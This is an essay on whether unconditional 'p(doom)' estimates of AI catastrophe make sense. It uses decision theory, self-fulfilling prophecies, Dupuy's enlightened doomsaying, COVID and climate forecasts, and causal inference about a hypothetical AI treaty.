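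He became frustrated when he kept hearing people at AI companies use the term "p(doom)" fatalistically, as if their own choices couldn't change the outcome. He therefore calls it a "conceptual hazard", meaning that just using the concept may lead you into mistakes. He thinks it serves mainly as marketing, since people pay attention when somebody they respect gives a very high or very low figure.

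But Nielsen is willing to forecast human choices. In the same essay he writes that humanity will probably build superintelligence within three decades, "absent a disaster or a major effort at slowdown". This estimate is conditional and includes a guess about what thousands of engineers and investors will decide. So his objection is best read as an objection to leaving the condition out.

A critic on LessWrong made a similar argument in 2026, using the example of whether you will say "Zimbabwe" out loud in the next 60 seconds. Someone watching you might reasonably give odds, but you can simply decide. The critic says you can be right about the future like a wizard, who discovers what will happen, or like a king, who decides it. In the critic's view, people who state an unconditional p(doom) talk like wizards about something over which they have at least a little of a king's power. The figure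 suggests that things will turn out fine, that they won't, or that the outcome is up to chance, and none of these gives anybody a reason to act.

One reader replied that the probability still exists. The reader was typing alone in a room with no reason to speak, and so was nearly certain not to say "Zimbabwe". That estimate already took the reader's control into account. The critic agreed that you can have a probability for something you largely control, but said that making a forecast can still cause you to overlook your control. This objection is much weaker, and a few extra words can answer it. For climate change, the critic suggests putting "if we keep going down this path" before the 50% chance of two degrees of warming.

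### Can you predict what you are deciding?

Some philosophers defend a stronger objection, that you shouldn't assign any probabilities to your options while you are deciding what to do. Isaac Levi summed this up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977) that the probabilities people assign to their own choices play no role in making those choices. Suppose an American president is deciding whether to make Marta's treaty a priority. She needs to know what would probably happen if she did and if she didn't, and which she would prefer. Whether she is 20% or 80% likely to choose the treaty doesn't affect that comparison.

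Spohn's other argument relies on the usual link between degrees of belief and betting odds. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs it with numbers that we can apply to a choice of wine. Suppose you prefer white, but would order red for anything over $4. Somebody offers you a ticket that costs $10 and pays $15 if you order red. You buy it and order red, because you gain $5. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $6 would gain you only $2, so you turn it down and order white. Yet both tickets offer the same odds, since each costs two-thirds of its prize. Your choices depend on how much you would gain, so they don't reveal any probability that you will order red.

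People do say things like "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn takes this to be a prediction that the circumstances for wearing them won't arise, since the weather probably won't be warm enough and nobody is likely to offer him 1,000 marks to do it. Once he has to decide whether to wear the shorts, the remark is out of place.

The ban extends to everything that depends on the act. Marta put the risk at 90% without the treaty and 10% with it. Suppose that the treaty has a 50% chance if the president makes it a priority and a 5% chance if she doesn't. The overall risk is then 50% if she tries and 86% if she doesn't. Marta's own estimate of 74% fits these figures if she thinks there is a one in three chance that the president will try:

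> (1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 86%) = 74%

Marta can say this without difficulty. But if the president says 74%, she is giving odds of one in three on a decision that is entirely hers. Spohn concluded that people who have no probabilities for their acts can't have an unconditional probability for anything that depends on those acts. On his view, the president can't have an overall estimate while she is deciding, only a separate estimate for each option.

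Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose you prefer red wine, and somebody offers you a ticket that pays $100 if you order it. You can buy the ticket and order red, so you lose nothing by paying any price up to $100. If the highest price you would pay measures your belief, then you are certain that you will order red. But Levi holds that an option isn't open to you if you are certain you won't take it. On that view, white was never an option, so the principles of rational choice had nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, he says that you shouldn't assign probabilities to what you will order. He argues that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in your decision, though he doesn't claim that having them is inconsistent.

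The replies mostly dispute the link between belief and betting. Rabinowicz compares Levi's buyer to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle. The driver is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but wouldn't accelerate without being sure of changing lanes. Similarly, you might be willing to both buy the ticket and order red, yet refuse to pay $100 for the ticket if you had any doubt about what you would order. Levi answered that in his example buying the ticket and ordering red are a single option, so the buyer can't be in doubt about what to order.

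Even if Levi is right about that, offering you a bet on whether you will do something can change how likely you are to do it, so the bet is a poor measure of what you believed beforehand. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. But if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he pictures himself still awake at 5 a.m., pounding his pillow. The offer would make him less confident of falling asleep, but that doesn't mean he was less confident before he heard it.

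Hájek also thinks the ban has absurd consequences. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't give a probability for going to Iraq, he can't give one for her worrying either. The consequence is even odder for p(doom), because anyone deciding whether to donate to Marta's campaign would have to give up their overall estimate until they had decided, if they thought the donation would make the slightest difference to the risk.

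In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), James Joyce argues that control gives us more evidence about our own acts, because our beliefs about them are closely tied to what causes them. If the president firmly decides to pursue the treaty, she has excellent evidence that she will, and her estimate of the overall risk can immediately fall to 50%. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) also accepts that a decision gives you a view of your future, but says this view rests on your reasons for acting.

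Liu and Price, who defend a version of Levi's thesis, think the disagreement with Joyce is largely about terminology. Hájek and Joyce seem to have the stronger argument about whether you can assign probabilities to your own choices while making them, but whether p(doom) makes sense doesn't depend on who is right. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a defender of these probabilities who agrees that "I am unlikely to do this, so I shouldn't" is always bad reasoning. Levi and Spohn allow probabilities for what would happen *if* you acted, and these include both a default estimate and an estimate of the risk under a policy.

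### Who is forecasting and who is choosing?

A more practical reply to Nielsen is that people forecast human choices all the time. One reader of his essay compared estimating p(doom) to asking in wartime whether we will win, or early in an epidemic whether the virus will overwhelm the country's hospitals. Both outcomes depend heavily on what people choose to do, but the questions still make sense.

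But they are more useful to some people than to others. Suppose hospitals have a 70% chance of being overwhelmed without a lockdown and a 10% chance with one, and there is a 50% chance of a lockdown. A hospital manager has no say in whether there is a lockdown, so she should prepare for the overall risk of 40%. The health minister can order one, so he needs to compare the 70% and 10% risks. He would be making a serious mistake if he heard "40%" and decided that the risk was too low to justify a lockdown.

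Most people are in the manager's position with AI, because nothing they do will change the overall risk by much. One LessWrong commenter estimated that the risk would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between the best and the worst they could personally do. Suppose Marta's own work, as opposed to the whole campaign, raises the chance of a treaty by a thousandth of a percentage point. Her overall estimate then falls from 74% to 73.9992%, so she can say "74%" without hiding any significant influence over the outcome.

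Even a small influence on the risk gives someone a reason to care, so another commenter was wrong to conclude that hardly anyone has one. If the catastrophe is extinction, lowering its probability by 0.0008 of a percentage point would save more than 60,000 lives on average. Marta's influence is small compared with the total risk but very large compared with what most people achieve in their jobs.

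This reply doesn't work for the president, whose decision changes the risk by 36 percentage points. If an aide asks her for the odds, she should give two figures, one for each option. Both include a guess about whether Beijing will sign, which she is as entitled to make as Marta is. She can forecast other people's choices as long as she doesn't average over her own.

The heads of AI companies are in between, and their odds depend heavily on which of their choices we consider. If the chief executive of the invented company that keeps building while asking for a law is only deciding whether to drop out of the race, she would put the risk at about 20% whether she drops out or not. But she may also be able to persuade her rivals to slow down, which could cut the risk to 5%. An executive who talks about the race as if she can't influence it has probably considered quitting but not persuading the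 others. She may also discourage them from slowing down by predicting in public that they won't.

A p(doom) need not have this effect inside the companies. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends the question for starting conversations with people who work on AI capabilities there. If someone answers 80%, the questioner knows to talk to them about what people in their position should be doing. The figure then leads directly to a discussion of the choices that Nielsen accuses company staff of ignoring.

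Large groups can have more influence than any of their members. If 10,000 people each did as much as Marta and their efforts simply added up, the chance of a treaty would rise by ten percentage points and the overall risk would fall from 74% to 66%. Some groups can also decide together. A parliament voting on a bill is in much the same position as the president, and its members shouldn't decide how to vote by asking how likely the bill is to pass. Yet party whips count likely votes during the debate. Hájek finds the ban on predicting your own choices especially implausible for groups. Parliaments are a good example, because some members can predict while others deliberate.

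A loose crowd of sympathizers can't take a vote, but the critic who asked about "Zimbabwe" argues that they are still acting collectively, because people who reason in the same way tend to reach the same decision. If thousands of others reason as you do, perhaps you should think of yourself as choosing for all of them. Readers disagreed about how far this goes. One suspected that the connection between people's decisions weakens very quickly as their ways of thinking diverge. Marta doesn't need to settle the question, because her own small effect is reason enough to campaign.

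### The Idle Argument

The fatalism that Nielsen heard at AI companies is much older than AI. Ancient philosophers discussed a version called the Idle Argument, so named because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero gives it in *On Fate* (44 BC). The argument is that if you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover, and the fated outcome will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

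The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who lived in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the argument, because an outcome may be fated together with the act that brings it about. Laius may be fated to have a son, Oedipus, but he still has to sleep with a woman to have him. Likewise, you may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because you did.

Marta's high estimate doesn't make her campaign pointless. Someone could object with the Idle Argument that if the catastrophe is coming, her campaign can't help, and if it isn't, nobody needs the campaign. On her figures, both claims are wrong. Humanity survives in 26 of her 100 possible futures, and 18 of those have a treaty. About 16 of the 18 would have ended in catastrophe without it, so most of the good outcomes depended on the treaty. The other 74 futures end in catastrophe, which a treaty would have prevented in about 64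 of them. Her 74% is the share of futures that end badly, and we can't infer from it how many would still end badly if governments acted differently.

Critics of high estimates often use only half of the argument. Those who say "We're doomed, so campaigning is pointless" use the half about the patient who won't recover. The radio host who heard Ines's 20% and wondered why parliament should get involved used the half about the patient who will. Both treat an overall estimate of the risk as if it would hold whatever anyone does.

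It is right to take the risk as given when a decision doesn't affect it. The Irish Times columnist who asked why anyone would invest in a pension could reasonably do this, because paying into a pension has no effect on whether AI kills everyone. A legislator deciding on a treaty can't take the risk as given unless she has some reason to think the treaty wouldn't change it.

Chrysippus also allowed for cases like this. He thought some outcomes were fated whatever anyone did, and gave the example of Socrates dying on a particular day. Marta's colleague who thinks the treaty is useless takes roughly this view of extinction, at least where the treaty is concerned.

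A patient could still reply to Chrysippus that he is apparently fated *not* to call the doctor, and so not call. Governments reason like this when they say that a treaty will never happen and therefore don't propose one. For a small country, that may be a sensible judgment about the United States and China, and a reason to put its diplomatic effort into something else. It makes much less sense for the president in the example, because the chance of a treaty is as low as 5% only if she doesn't try.

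## What happens when a warning changes behaviour?

A chief executive who publicly predicts that no AI company will slow down gives her rivals a reason not to slow down. A campaigner who announces a 90% risk of extinction hopes to frighten people into reducing it. If people act on either forecast, it helps to change the outcome, so the campaigner's figure may be wrong once people believe it, even if it was right when she calculated it.

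### Merton's bank

The best-known name for this problem comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), in which he imagines a flourishing bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its debts, and depositors queue up to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals cause the bank to fail and make the rumour true.

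Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predictions about Halley's comet don't affect its orbit. In his example, a rumour ruins a bank that would otherwise have survived for years. He also noticed that the prophet will afterwards cite events as proof of having been right all along.

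In a footnote, Merton mentions the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which doesn't come true because people change their behaviour in response to it. It is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. An announced p(doom) could be self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

### A model of an announcement

Suppose a panel of experts announces that the risk of extinction is *p*, and everybody believes it. The risk is really 80% without a treaty and 20% with one. The more frightened people are, the likelier a treaty becomes, and to keep things simple, the chance of a treaty equals the announced figure. The overall risk is then:

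> actual risk = (*p* × 0.2) + ((1 − *p*) × 0.8) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*

If the panel announces 80%, the risk falls to 32%. If the panel then corrects its figure to 32%, people relax and the risk rises to 61%. Further corrections would bring it to 44% and then 54%, closer to 50% each time. Only 50%, which mathematicians call a fixed point, is still true once the panel has announced it, because 0.8 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.5.

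Announcing 50% would be accurate, because it would leave the risk at 50%, whereas announcing 100% would cut the risk to 20%. The panel therefore has a motive to exaggerate. But exaggeration works only while people trust the panel. If they discovered the exaggeration and halved every figure the panel gave, announcing 100% would have the same effect as announcing 50% does now, and the risk would be 50%. That is much higher than the 32% the panel could achieve by announcing 80% to people who believed it.

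The panel can avoid this problem by announcing "80% without a treaty, 20% with one". If people respond to this as they would to a bare 80%, the risk falls to 32% and the announcement is still correct. The 80% is a default estimate, so it leaves out any effect the announcement has on policy, whereas an overall estimate would have to allow for all the effects of its own publication. The default estimate can still go out of date if the announcement changes something other than policy. For example, frightened engineers might do more safety work without any new law, which would bring the risk without a treaty below 80%.

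Now suppose that fear has the opposite effect. Two countries are deciding whether to race to build superintelligence. The risk is 20% if they hold back and 90% if they race, and this time the chance of a race equals the announced figure:

> actual risk = ((1 − *p*) × 0.2) + (*p* × 0.9) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*

Announcing a higher estimate now raises the risk. If the panel starts at 20% and keeps correcting itself, its estimate climbs to 34%, 44% and 51%, and approaches the fixed point of 67%. The panel is honestly trying to be accurate, but each correction raises the risk further.

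| Announced risk | Actual risk if fear brings a treaty | Actual risk if fear brings a race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 68% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 80% | 32% | 76% |
| 100% | 20% | 90% |

Real responses wouldn't follow straight lines like these. People might work harder as the figure rose from 10% to 50%, then give up at 99%. Merton's bank doesn't fit a straight line either, because two opposite beliefs about it would each come true. If depositors think the bank is safe, they leave their money there and it is safe. A race could also work this way. Suppose the risk is 20% if the two countries hold back and 90% if they race, and they race only if the announced risk is above one half. Forecasts of 20% and 90% would then both be accurate if announced, so the panel couldn't choose between them on accuracy.

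### Public alarm and the race

The treaty version fits public alarm better, because voters who think AI might kill them have little to gain from a race and can press governments to prevent one. The warnings of September 2026 got lawmakers' attention, but that doesn't mean a treaty will follow, and nobody has measured how much a warning lowers the risk.

The race version fits companies or governments that each expect the other to go ahead. Merton gives the example of two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, weapons pile up on both sides, and the expectation of war helps cause it.

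Whether a prediction of an AI race is self-fulfilling depends on what the racers want. Take the company that would put the risk at 20% if everyone raced, 21% if it alone dropped out, and 5% if everyone slowed down. Suppose it would also put the risk at 10% if it alone kept racing. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that its rivals will slow down, racing gives a risk of 19% and slowing down gives 19.4%, so it races. If it thinks the chance is 30%, racing gives 17% and slowing down gives 16.2%, so it slows down. The two choices are equally risky when the chance is one in six. If all the companies reason like this, a forecast that hardly anyone will slow down comes true if they believe it, and so does a more hopeful forecast.

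This company cares only about avoiding extinction, which makes it unusually easy to persuade. A company that also wants profits, or a government that wants military power, may prefer to race even if it is sure that its rivals will stop. In that case the pessimistic forecast is correct, and a more hopeful one wouldn't prevent the race.

The effect of a warning also depends on the reason for pessimism. The claim that superintelligence would kill us whoever builds it gives both sides a reason to stop, whereas the claim that the other side will build it whatever we do gives both a reason to continue, at least if they think being first would make them safer. An overall estimate of 90% combines these two claims, so a minister who hears it can't tell whether the speaker distrusts the technology or the Chinese government. A default estimate with a separate figure for the risk under a treaty gives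 the minister less excuse to conclude that a race is inevitable.

Merton thought that people could stop a self-fulfilling prophecy by giving up the belief that started it, but he doubted that telling them the truth would usually be enough. He was writing mainly about racial prejudice, where people can point to "facts" that their own discrimination has produced. Rival governments can similarly cite each other's preparations as proof of bad faith. This is one argument for inspections, which let each side check what the other is doing without trusting a forecast.

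### Jonas's defence of the alarmist

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people who warn of disaster should want to be wrong. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be a great injustice to mock the "alarmists" if the disaster doesn't happen, because "to have been wrong may have been their merit". Dupuy quotes this passage approvingly in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*.

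Cassandra, in Greek myth, made true prophecies that nobody believed. The summary of Jonas's symposium paper, in *The Heuristics of Fear*, describes him as hoping to be a "Cassandra in reverse", whose warnings people would believe and therefore prevent from coming true. He thought fear could be useful because it would lead people to protect themselves against their own technology.

Jonas's defence answers the charge that campaigners contradict themselves, because they warn of a disaster in order to prevent it. But it doesn't show that any particular warning was correct. There is also no disaster after a false alarm, and the person who raised it can always say that disaster was avoided because people listened.

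Jonas was also wary of probabilities. According to Dupuy and Grinbaum's *Living with Uncertainty* (2005), he held that the stakes are now so high that weighing uncertain outcomes by their chances is irresponsible, and that we should look at the worst case and make sure it never happens. That rule is hard to follow when each option has a terrible worst case. Enforcing a ban on superintelligence might start a war, for example, while not enforcing one might allow extinction. To choose between them, a government needs some idea of how likely each outcome is.

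### Dupuy's objection

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy shares Jonas's aim but thinks an ordinary warning is too weak to achieve it. Such a warning describes what will happen if nobody acts. To Dupuy, this isn't strictly a prediction, because it describes a possible future, not the actual one. He compares it to a radio traffic report that mentions congestion to keep drivers away from it.

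Dupuy complains that people don't act on a catastrophe they regard as merely possible. As long as they picture the future as a tree with many branches, they can hope to end up on a good one. They may accept experts' evidence that disaster is coming, but Dupuy writes in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse* that "we do not believe what we know". He quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible.

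If Dupuy is right, a default estimate may be accurate and still fail to prompt anyone to act. It is accurate because it is conditional, but listeners can then assume that the condition won't be met.

But his own evidence partly supports a different explanation. He cites an "inverse principle of risk evaluation", which David Fleming drew from numerous examples: a community tends to recognise a risk only as far as it thinks solutions exist. On that account, people ignore a danger because they can't see what to do about it, and making the danger seem more certain won't help them much. Announcing the estimate together with a policy that could lower it would help more. So when a campaigner gives a high estimate and then asks for a treaty, which critics call incoherent, the request may be what makes the estimate believable.

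### Can the future be fixed and still avoidable?

Dupuy's remedy is "enlightened doomsaying", in which people treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, imagine looking back on it, and act now to prevent it.

He illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of predicting a flood that nobody believes in, so he puts on mourning clothes and goes into the city. When people ask who has died, he tells them they have. When they ask when it happened, he answers, "Tomorrow." That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false".

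Taken literally, the proposal contradicts itself, because if the catastrophe is fixed, nothing people do will avert it. Anyone who really believed it was fixed would also have a strong reason to accept the Idle Argument and do nothing.

Dupuy imagines people agreeing on a picture of the future that is terrible enough to repel them and credible enough to make them prevent it. He admits that such a picture refutes itself, because people would prevent what it predicts. His solution is to add the words "barring an accident". There must be some small probability, which he calls ε, that prevention will fail. That possibility keeps people afraid of the catastrophe, so prevention works with a probability of 1 − ε. If ε were zero, there would be nothing to fear and prevention would stop working.

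The announcement model can represent this without any new theory of time. Suppose people do everything they can if the panel announces any risk above zero, which lowers the risk to 1%, and do nothing if it announces zero, which leaves the risk at 80%. An announcement of 1% would then be accurate. But this requires people to respond to a 1% risk as energetically as to certain death, and Dupuy's original complaint was that people don't take mere possibilities seriously.

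Dupuy would reject this translation, because he and Grinbaum insist that the tiny weight is not a probability of the catastrophe. They call the catastrophe "altogether inevitable" but also say that it will not occur if people apply the method correctly. Their example is a London police chief who said in 2004 that a terrorist attack was bound to get through eventually and that his job was to make sure it didn't. His remark makes sense because there are many plots, so he can expect one to succeed someday and still try to stop each one. Human extinction is different because after one failure nobody would be left to prevent another.

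Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, reconstructs the theory without a formal contradiction by letting the truth of a prediction change over time. The prediction that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by some future date is true when people make it. If the date arrives and nothing has happened, the prediction is false from then on. Most people would simply say that such a prediction turned out to be wrong.

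Dupuy might not mind doubts about whether his theory of time is true. According to Shores, he only wants it to be consistent and useful, much as a physicist may choose whichever geometry is convenient. But Shores also doubts that it is useful, because the method requires people, including those who profit from the present course, to agree on the future they are trying to escape. Anyone who notices how unlikely that is may lose heart. Yudkowsky's warning about convenient assumptions applies here too.

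Enlightened doomsaying makes more sense as an exercise than as a belief. A government could imagine that AI had already killed nearly everyone and ask what it should have done in 2026. That might make the danger vivid without requiring anyone to believe that the catastrophe is certain. To choose a policy, though, the government would have to go back to comparing the possible futures under each option.

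### 510,000 deaths or 20,000?

In March 2020, many readers thought forecasters had changed their minds when only the conditions of their forecast had changed. On March 16, Neil Ferguson and other researchers at Imperial College London published *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no interventions or changes in people's behaviour. The projection assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others and that about 81% of the population would catch the virus (World Economic Forum, 2020).

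The same report projected far fewer deaths under suppression, a package of measures strict enough to make the epidemic shrink. If each infected person infected 2.6 others, for example, the report projected 550,000 deaths with no action and between 12,000 and 120,000 with suppression, depending on which measures the government took and how full it let intensive care units get before acting.

Britain announced a lockdown on March 23. Two days later, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably not exceed 20,000. The Federalist's *The Scientist Whose Doomsday Pandemic Model Predicted Armageddon* (2020) reported that he was "now retracting his modeling". According to The Dispatch's *Did a British Scientist Retract His Prediction*, many people on Twitter wondered whether the lockdown had been based on one rogue scientist's panic.

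Ferguson hadn't retracted his estimate of 500,000 deaths. He said it was unchanged and that the lower estimate of 20,000 reflected the lockdown, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *‘Confusion’* (2020). A critic found it suspicious that he credited the lockdown after two days, when lockdowns were supposed to take at least two weeks to work. In reply, the American Institute for Economic Research pointed out that the 20,000 figure came from the March 16 report and was "the same old estimate". Ferguson was forecasting the lockdown's effect, so he didn't have to wait to observe it.

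The 510,000 estimate, however, assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, which AIER called implausible. Even without a lockdown, people who saw hospitals filling up would have stayed at home. The risk under unchanged policy was therefore probably lower than 510,000, although the model also left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused. Ordinary caution accounted for part of the difference between 510,000 and 20,000, so it would be a mistake to credit the lockdown with all of it. An estimate of AI risk "if nobody does anything" would exaggerate the effect of a treaty in the same way.

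The lower figure was too low. Britain had recorded more than 20,000 deaths by the end of April 2020, and the eventual total was many times higher. Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson talks modelling, lockdown and scientific advice with MPs* reports some of the reasons Ferguson later gave. Travellers from Italy and Spain had brought in many more infections than his team expected. The team had assumed that border checks missed two-thirds of infections, when the true share was nearer 90%. It had also expected care homes to be better protected. Because the government imposed a lockdown, events could directly test the lower figure but not the higher one, which assumed no action.

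### What counts as business as usual?

Climate scientists have argued for longer about the assumptions behind high figures. Many of the most alarming climate projections use a scenario called RCP8.5, the highest of four standard pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100. Researchers and journalists often described it as "business as usual".

In a 2020 comment in Nature, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that it was misleading to call the emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual". They said it was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and that reaching it would require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that the scenario matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1% and was still useful for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that energy forecasts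 already put future fossil fuel emissions well below the scenario's.

They were partly arguing about facts, such as how much coal the world will burn. But "business as usual" can also mean a world with no climate policy, a world that keeps its present policies, or the future the speaker thinks most likely. The second meaning changes over time. Once governments have subsidised solar panels and made them cheap, keeping policy unchanged leads to lower emissions than it would have twenty years earlier. A default estimate should therefore state what it assumes about policy, and as of what date.

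By 2024, Ord thought it was clear that the world was not on RCP8.5, the high-emissions pathway, and was heading somewhere between the two lowest pathways. He gave two reasons why the danger from climate change looked smaller than when he wrote *The Precipice*. People had reduced the risk by responding to the threat, which kept emissions lower than they would have been under business as usual. Scientists had also learned that the risk of extreme warming had been smaller than they feared, because they had narrowed the range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

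A forecast of harm can fall because people acted on an earlier warning, or because new evidence shows that the warning overstated the risk. Only the second kind of change counts against the warning. A newspaper that reports "scientists lower their climate forecast" doesn't tell readers which kind it was.

### When nothing happens

Dupuy notes that after a successful warning, the effort of prevention looks useless, because the catastrophe didn't happen and so seems impossible again. A short calculation shows how little anyone can learn from its absence.

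Suppose Marta puts the risk of extinction at 90% without a treaty and 10% with one, a sceptic thinks there is no risk either way, and you give each a 50% chance of being right. If governments adopt and enforce the treaty and humanity survives, your confidence in Marta should fall only to 47%, because she thought that outcome 90% likely and the sceptic thought it certain. If humanity survives without a treaty, your confidence in her should fall to 9%. Survival after an effective response is therefore weak evidence about who was right.

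The "millennium bug", or Y2K, is an example of a warning that changed behaviour. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and air traffic control, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. On January 1, 2000, very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had been a hoax, and the outcome was consistent with both explanations.

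Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain on preparing for Y2K, yet they too had few serious problems. This suggests that the most alarming forecasts were exaggerated. But those countries also used software that American companies had already repaired, and some relied less on computers. A successful AI treaty would leave even less to compare, because no country would have built superintelligence.

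Estimates of the lives a policy saved can't settle whether the original forecast was right if they depend on that forecast. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* describes a team's comparison of actual deaths with the number its model predicted without any measures. If the model exaggerated how many people would have died, it also exaggerated how many the measures saved.

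Scientists had better evidence about the ozone layer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit the gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the worst damage never happened, which alone would be weak evidence that the chemists were right. But in 1985, before the agreement, British researchers had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987, instruments on aircraft found that ozone was disappearing where a chlorine compound produced by the gases was most concentrated. Scientists could therefore confirm the mechanism from limited damage, without waiting to see what would happen if nobody acted.

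## What must an estimate say to show that a policy would help?

The treaty may not cause the whole drop from Marta's 90% risk without one to her 10% risk with one, as she has assumed so far. Governments willing to sign it might also fund more safety research or inspect AI companies more strictly, and the treaty wouldn't be the cause of any drop in risk that resulted from those measures.

### A treaty that does nothing

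Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Governments are cautious about AI in 50 of them, where the risk is 10%, and careless in the other 50, where it is 70%. The treaty is an empty declaration that changes neither figure. Cautious governments sign it in 40 of their 50 futures, while careless governments sign it in only 10 of theirs.

| | Cautious futures | Careless futures | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
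| Treaty | 40, with 4 catastrophes | 10, with 7 catastrophes | 11 in 50, or 22% |
| No treaty | 10, with 1 catastrophe | 40, with 28 catastrophes | 29 in 50, or 58% |

The treaty would not change the overall risk, which would be 40% whether governments signed in all 100 futures or in none. A forecaster who says "22% if there is a treaty, 58% if there isn't" is still right, but a minister would be wrong to conclude from this that the treaty would cut the risk by 36 points.

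The computer scientist Judea Pearl built much of his work on causation, including the book *Causality* (2000), around this difference between observing and intervening. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. In Pearl's notation, the probability of a catastrophe when we observe a treaty is P(catastrophe | treaty), and the probability when somebody imposes a treaty is P(catastrophe | do(treaty)). The "do" means that the treaty is introduced without changing the things that usually lead to one, such as how cautious governments are.

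Both figures are averages of the same 10% and 70%, with different weights. If you observe a treaty, you learn that you are probably in a cautious future, because 80% of the futures with treaties are cautious:

> observing: (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.22

If somebody imposes a treaty, you learn nothing about which kind of future you are in, so the weights stay at one half:

> intervening: (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40

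The policy effect is the difference between the risks with and without the policy when you intervene. Here it is zero.

The same error can also hide a policy that works. Houses with fire engines outside are much more likely to burn down than other houses, because people call the fire brigade when there is a fire. Governments may likewise sign a treaty mostly when AI has already frightened them. Suppose AI is hard to control in half of all futures, where the risk of extinction without a treaty is 80%, and easy to control in the other half, where that risk is 10%. Suppose also that a treaty halves the risk in both. If governments sign it in 80% of the hard futures and 20% of the easy ones, the risk is 33% in futures with a treaty and 24% in futures without one. The treaty appears to increase the risk, though imposing it in every future would cut the overall risk from 45%, the level with no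 treaty in any future, to 22.5%.

Marta's own figures could hide the same problem. She imagined 20 futures with a treaty, 2 of which end in catastrophe, and 80 without one, 72 of which do. Suppose governments are cautious in 16 of the 20 treaty futures, all of which survive, and careless in the other 4, half of which are lost. Suppose they are also cautious in 16 of the 80 futures without a treaty, half of which are lost, and careless in the other 64, all of which are lost, so that the totals match hers. If governments adopted the treaty in all 100 futures, the 32 cautious ones would survive and half of the 68 careless ones would be lost, for a risk of 34%. If they adopted it in none, the risk would be 84%. The treaty would therefore lower the risk by 50 percentage points, and the other 30 points of her 80-point gap would arise because cautious governments are more likely to sign.

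Her overall estimate is still 74%, because it depends only on the observed figures, but her campaign is worth less. Raising the chance of a treaty from 20% to 25% would lower the overall risk to 71.5%, not to 70% as in the simpler calculation. That would still save about 200 million lives on average, so she has no reason to stop, but a policy with a smaller gap to begin with might no longer be justified at all.

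### When a betting market is right and its readers are wrong

Asking many forecasters doesn't remove the difficulty. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, users can answer "conditional pairs", in which they estimate how likely an outcome is if some event happens and how likely it is if the event doesn't. Once it's clear whether the event happened, the site scores the estimate that applies and cancels the other. Conditional betting markets do the same with money. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments use markets like these to choose policies.

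Nobody could collect on a bet on extinction, so suppose a market is about an AI accident that kills a million people, with the same probabilities as for the useless treaty. A ticket pays $100 if the accident happens, and buyers get their money back if there is no treaty. The ticket is worth $22. A trader who pays $40 for it because he knows the treaty is useless will lose $18 on average each time governments sign. Well-informed traders will therefore push the price to $22, and the price of the matching ticket for a world without a treaty to $58. Both prices are accurate forecasts, but a government that used them to measure the treaty's effect would wrongly conclude that the treaty greatly reduces the risk.

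One remedy is to decide some cases by lottery. If a government left the decision to chance in one case out of twenty, and the prediction market paid out only in those cases, signing would no longer be evidence that the government was cautious. That might work for small programmes that a government can start in some towns and not in others, but it won't work for a treaty on superintelligence, because no responsible government would decide by lottery whether to sign one.

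Forecasters could also compare the extinction risk if 67 senators vote for a treaty with the risk if 66 do. The US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, which is 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. America would be about equally cautious in both cases, so most of the difference in risk should come from the treaty. The comparison is less informative about a treaty that passes easily, which other countries would probably take more seriously.

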